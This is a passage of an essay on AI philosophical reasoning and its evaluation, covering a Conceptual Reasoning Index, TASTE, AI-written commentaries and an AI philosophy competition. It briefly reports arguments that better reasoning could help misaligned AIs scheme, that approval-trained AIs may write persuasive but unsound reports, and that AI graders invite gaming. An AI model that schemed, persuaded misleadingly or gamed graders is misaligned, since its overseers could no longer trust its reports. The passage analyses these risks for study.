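Another reader thought Dai's argument might depend on imagining the AI as a single agent that both does philosophy and acts on it. Developers could instead divide the work among different systems. One would do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent that acts on the results. Another would use that research to plan strategy on behalf of people or institutions. Others would be tools that follow instructions and don't attempt philosophy. The reader wasn't sure this would remove the conflict.

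Dai's assumptions allow for the idea. His argument applies to AIs whose philosophical beliefs can influence their actions, and he expects this to be true of AIs for the foreseeable future. His robot with the loudspeaker, by contrast, could conclude that its instructions were wrong but could only say so.

On the farms, the research system might conclude that insects matter and write a report. The owners would read it and could show it to critics, including other AIs, before deciding what to do. The system that sprays the fields would follow their instructions, so it would not stop using pesticides without the owners' approval.

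The separation becomes less secure when the system that plans strategy has to use the research. If the research report gives a theory of which creatures matter, the system has to understand the theory well enough to extend it sensibly to cases the report doesn't mention, such as a new kind of farmed shrimp. That takes a good deal of philosophical competence, and a system that understands the arguments may also find them convincing. Developers could prevent this by limiting the system's philosophical ability, but it would then apply the theory badly or have to ask the owners about every new case.

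The owners would also have to judge the reports. If the research system learned from human approval, its reports may be more persuasive than sound, and it could influence every farm in the country without controlling any of them. Giving people the final decision works best when they have time to argue about a report before acting on it, but competitors who let a single AI both think and act will usually be faster.

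## What tests of current AI systems show

The farm owners could better decide how far to trust an AI's report about insects if they knew how well that AI can judge an argument. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly by comparing an AI's judgements with those of human experts, because philosophical questions rarely have established answers to check against.

The broadest attempt is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic released in August 2026. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use "conceptual reasoning" for work on questions where evidence is limited and nobody can verify the answer in practice, so people have to rely on argument. The index combines three tests:

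| Test | Weight | What the model does | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60 percent | Rates arguments against a text | Agreement with expert raters |
| ACCoRD | 20 percent | States probabilities and preferences | Consistency |
| DTBench | 20 percent | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers |

### Rating arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains 560 texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* and explain why they rate arguments rather than conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases.

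Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales: how central its target is to the text, how well its attack succeeds, how many of its claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it sticks to one issue, and how good it is overall.

One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything she believes is true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because a report of someone's moral belief only states a fact about that person. Another critic objects that the moral claim is in the second premise, since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true accepts her moral beliefs. The same experts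 gave this objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first objection 0.9.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains how the ratings become a score. Let *x*ᵢ be the model's overall rating of argument *i* and *y*ᵢ the experts' average overall rating, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*. The Pearson correlation between them is

r = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

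and the LMCA score is 100 times *r*. Suppose the experts rate four arguments 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model has given a worthless argument half marks. A model can therefore do well by sorting arguments correctly, even if it can't tell when all of them are bad.

Experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge's ratings would correlate with the experts' at about 0.85. Since 0.85² is about 0.72, roughly 28 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings would then be noise.

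To see how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people separately rate about 50 arguments and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They told the raters to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained large, including one about how compelling an imaginary case was. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one argument whose conclusion some accepted and others rejected. This is good evidence for Bentham's Bulldog's idea that judges can grade reasoning separately from conclusions.

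Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and most had no second rater. LMCA therefore mainly measures agreement with one careful person, and a model with better judgment than hers would lose points where they disagreed. Models might also use style to predict the ratings. In the earlier version, the long objections that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, while those written by AIs were disproportionately weak.

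LMCA has a fixed rubric, and its texts defend someone else's position. A self-correcting mind would have to recognise good objections to its own views, and sometimes to its own rubric. Developers could test the first ability by using a model's earlier answers as the texts and checking whether good objections lead it to revise them more often than bad ones do.

Researchers can also use LMCA to test how well a model argues. One model writes a new objection, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing objections. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an evaluation ladder. The ratings don't yet count toward the index.

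### Consistency and decision theory

ACCoRD checks whether the beliefs and preferences a model reports fit together, so it needs no expert opinions about the answers. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that digital minds can suffer. If another copy of it gives a 40 percent chance that they can suffer and deserve legal protection, the model is inconsistent, because two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked and selected from nearly 14,000 written by AIs.

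The test can't show which of the two numbers was wrong, and it wouldn't count against Nadia's neighbour, who believed that only humans matter.

DTBench contains questions about decisions in which someone has predicted what the agent will do, as in Newcomb's problem, or in which the agent is dealing with copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing gets 40 percent of them right. Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right, but a question can still have a correct answer if it is about what a particular theory implies. For example, if Newcomb's predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a theory that treats actions as evidence values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

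Another 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. They don't count toward the score because they have no agreed answers. Excluding them makes DTBench the only part of the index that measures correctness, but it also leaves out the choice between decision theories, which a mind that revises its own standards would have to make.

### The scores so far

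If an ideal judge scores 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests, the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many other tests but not on this index, although Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly. Scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA scores to start nearing their ceiling in about a year.

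The table shows how badly each model did at picking the better of two objections to the same text. Mistakes count more when Cooper had rated the objections further apart. Results for older models come from the earlier version of LMCA.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

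Models that are better at other things are mostly better at this too, which fits Rohin Shah's expectation that philosophical ability would grow along with other abilities. However, letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It slightly reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 and increased that of Claude Sonnet 4, both within the margin of uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, that is a bad sign for Shulman's plan, which relies on rules of reasoning carrying over from questions with checkable answers to philosophy. But the models date from 2025, and nobody has tested the guess directly.

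Some people don't want the scores to rise faster. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at this kind of reasoning is largely what stops them from scheming. Better reasoning could turn scattered bad tendencies into a coherent bad plan. Supporters of the work accept that the risk is serious but expect the work to speed up safety research more than scheming. The index can't resolve this disagreement because none of its tests measures what a model does after it reaches a new conclusion about its own aims.

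### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

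They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77 percent of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60 percent, or about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, so when several models take the test, one could easily score that high by luck. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index, performed near chance.

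Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and the test has too few pairs to show reliably which of them is better. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 percent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

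In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers could at least discuss their disagreements before settling on a score. Letting several models argue before they choose would show whether discussion improves their choices.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with a completely fixed idea of good research could get a perfect score. The task also differs from philosophy because somebody can carry out a research proposal and see what happens, whereas no comparable experiment would settle a dispute about whether insects matter morally. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test built from points in long tasks where an AI agent had to choose between two directions, and the later outcome determines which choice was better. It also cites work showing that people's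 judgements of ideas often reverse once someone has tried the ideas. So a model that disagrees with the researchers in TASTE may sometimes be right, and experiments could eventually show this.

Another possible standard is what a research community does next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The AIs had read the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025. They were better at finding the right directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the AIs had not simply found good ideas that humans missed. Philosophers could build a similar test, but they agree on so little that matching their next papers would be weak evidence of being right.

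### A philosophy paper for a dollar

Other researchers have AIs write philosophy. *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"; Takeshita and Matsuda, 2026), presented at Japan's annual language processing conference, describes a system that reads a philosophy paper and writes a commentary of 3,000 to 4,000 words. The system produces five ideas, rates them for relevance, originality, strength and significance, and develops the best one. It then plans the paragraphs, writes an outline and writes the commentary. At each of these four stages, a language model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it once. With GPT-5.2, a commentary cost about a dollar.

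Takeshita and Matsuda tried the system on a paper of their own, so they could judge the results in detail. GPT-5.2 graded the commentaries with a published rubric for philosophy papers, which gives the most weight to argument, understanding and originality. GPT-5.2's own commentaries averaged over 85 out of 100. Because it might have favoured its own work, GPT-5 also graded the commentaries, and GPT-5.2's still scored highest. But no papers by humans were graded this way, so we can't tell how good a score of 85 is.

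The two philosophers' own opinion is more informative. They thought the summaries of their paper were hard to distinguish from a human's. The criticisms were well organised and clearly identified weaknesses, but sometimes didn't go deep enough. GPT-5.2 also kept producing much the same idea. In all five runs, its criticism of the paper's reasoning was that the proposed view didn't deal adequately with the problem. The weaker GPT-5-mini produced more varied ideas. If this is typical, running the system a thousand times would mostly produce versions of the same objection.

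Their paper was about which intuition to trust when small changes to an imaginary case produce conflicting ones, so the system was criticising a proposed standard for philosophical evidence. This is closer to what a self-correcting mind must do than anything in the index. But the system's own standards stayed the same throughout, because people had written the criteria it used to judge its drafts.

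Using AI graders also creates an incentive to write what they will rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, though the result may not be what the user wanted. Takeshita and Matsuda plan to have people review future papers without telling the reviewers that an AI wrote the papers.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that keeps a record people can inspect. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype that stores each argument's premises together with a claim about how they support the conclusion. Later inquiries can challenge that claim as well as the premises, so the prototype can reconsider a step in its reasoning. It also uses the proof-checking language Lean to check arguments that someone has formalised. Lean can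 show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

### The competition and its critics

The AI Philosophy Competition will provide a larger test with human judges. Entrants could submit up to three essays, mostly written by AI, by 31 October 2026, along with a report on how they produced each one. The judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, will announce the winners at the end of January 2027. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 is set aside to reward creative methods.

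The results of the AI philosophy competition will show how highly philosophers rate the best essays, which mostly measures skill in argument. They won't show whether the conclusions are true or how an AI would revise its own views. Entrants could also generate hundreds of essays and submit the best, so the quality of a winning essay might depend as much on the person who chose it as on the AI. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter praised the judges but noted that they lean toward technical areas, where language models might do better.

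In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes this, although he notes that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, published on Leiter's blog in August 2026, the philosopher Dan Kaufman thinks such enthusiasts misunderstand what philosophy is for. He argues that millennia of disagreement show it will never produce a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is more like literature, where it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them, and he considers talking with other philosophers essential to the work.

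One commenter gave the familiar reply that solved questions, such as whether matter consists of atoms, leave philosophy for the sciences. Another suggested that even if philosophers don't accumulate truths, they accumulate results about which theories face which objections. AIs should be very good at this, because much of it is trying one combination after another. A third pointed out that even if philosophy aims at truths, philosophers may gain something from working them out for themselves.

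Kaufman's argument is strongest for people who do philosophy for its own sake. The farm owners need to know whether to spray the fields, and they care less about whose voice the answer is in. But if the right answer is the one people would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith suggests, the owners may have to do some of the reflecting themselves.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as philosophical thinking. They may have been moving the goalposts, or they may have learned that fluent, well-organised prose is poor evidence of philosophical thought. The change in their standard isn't enough to show which. Philosophers could make this easier to judge by writing down their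 criteria before they read more AI answers.
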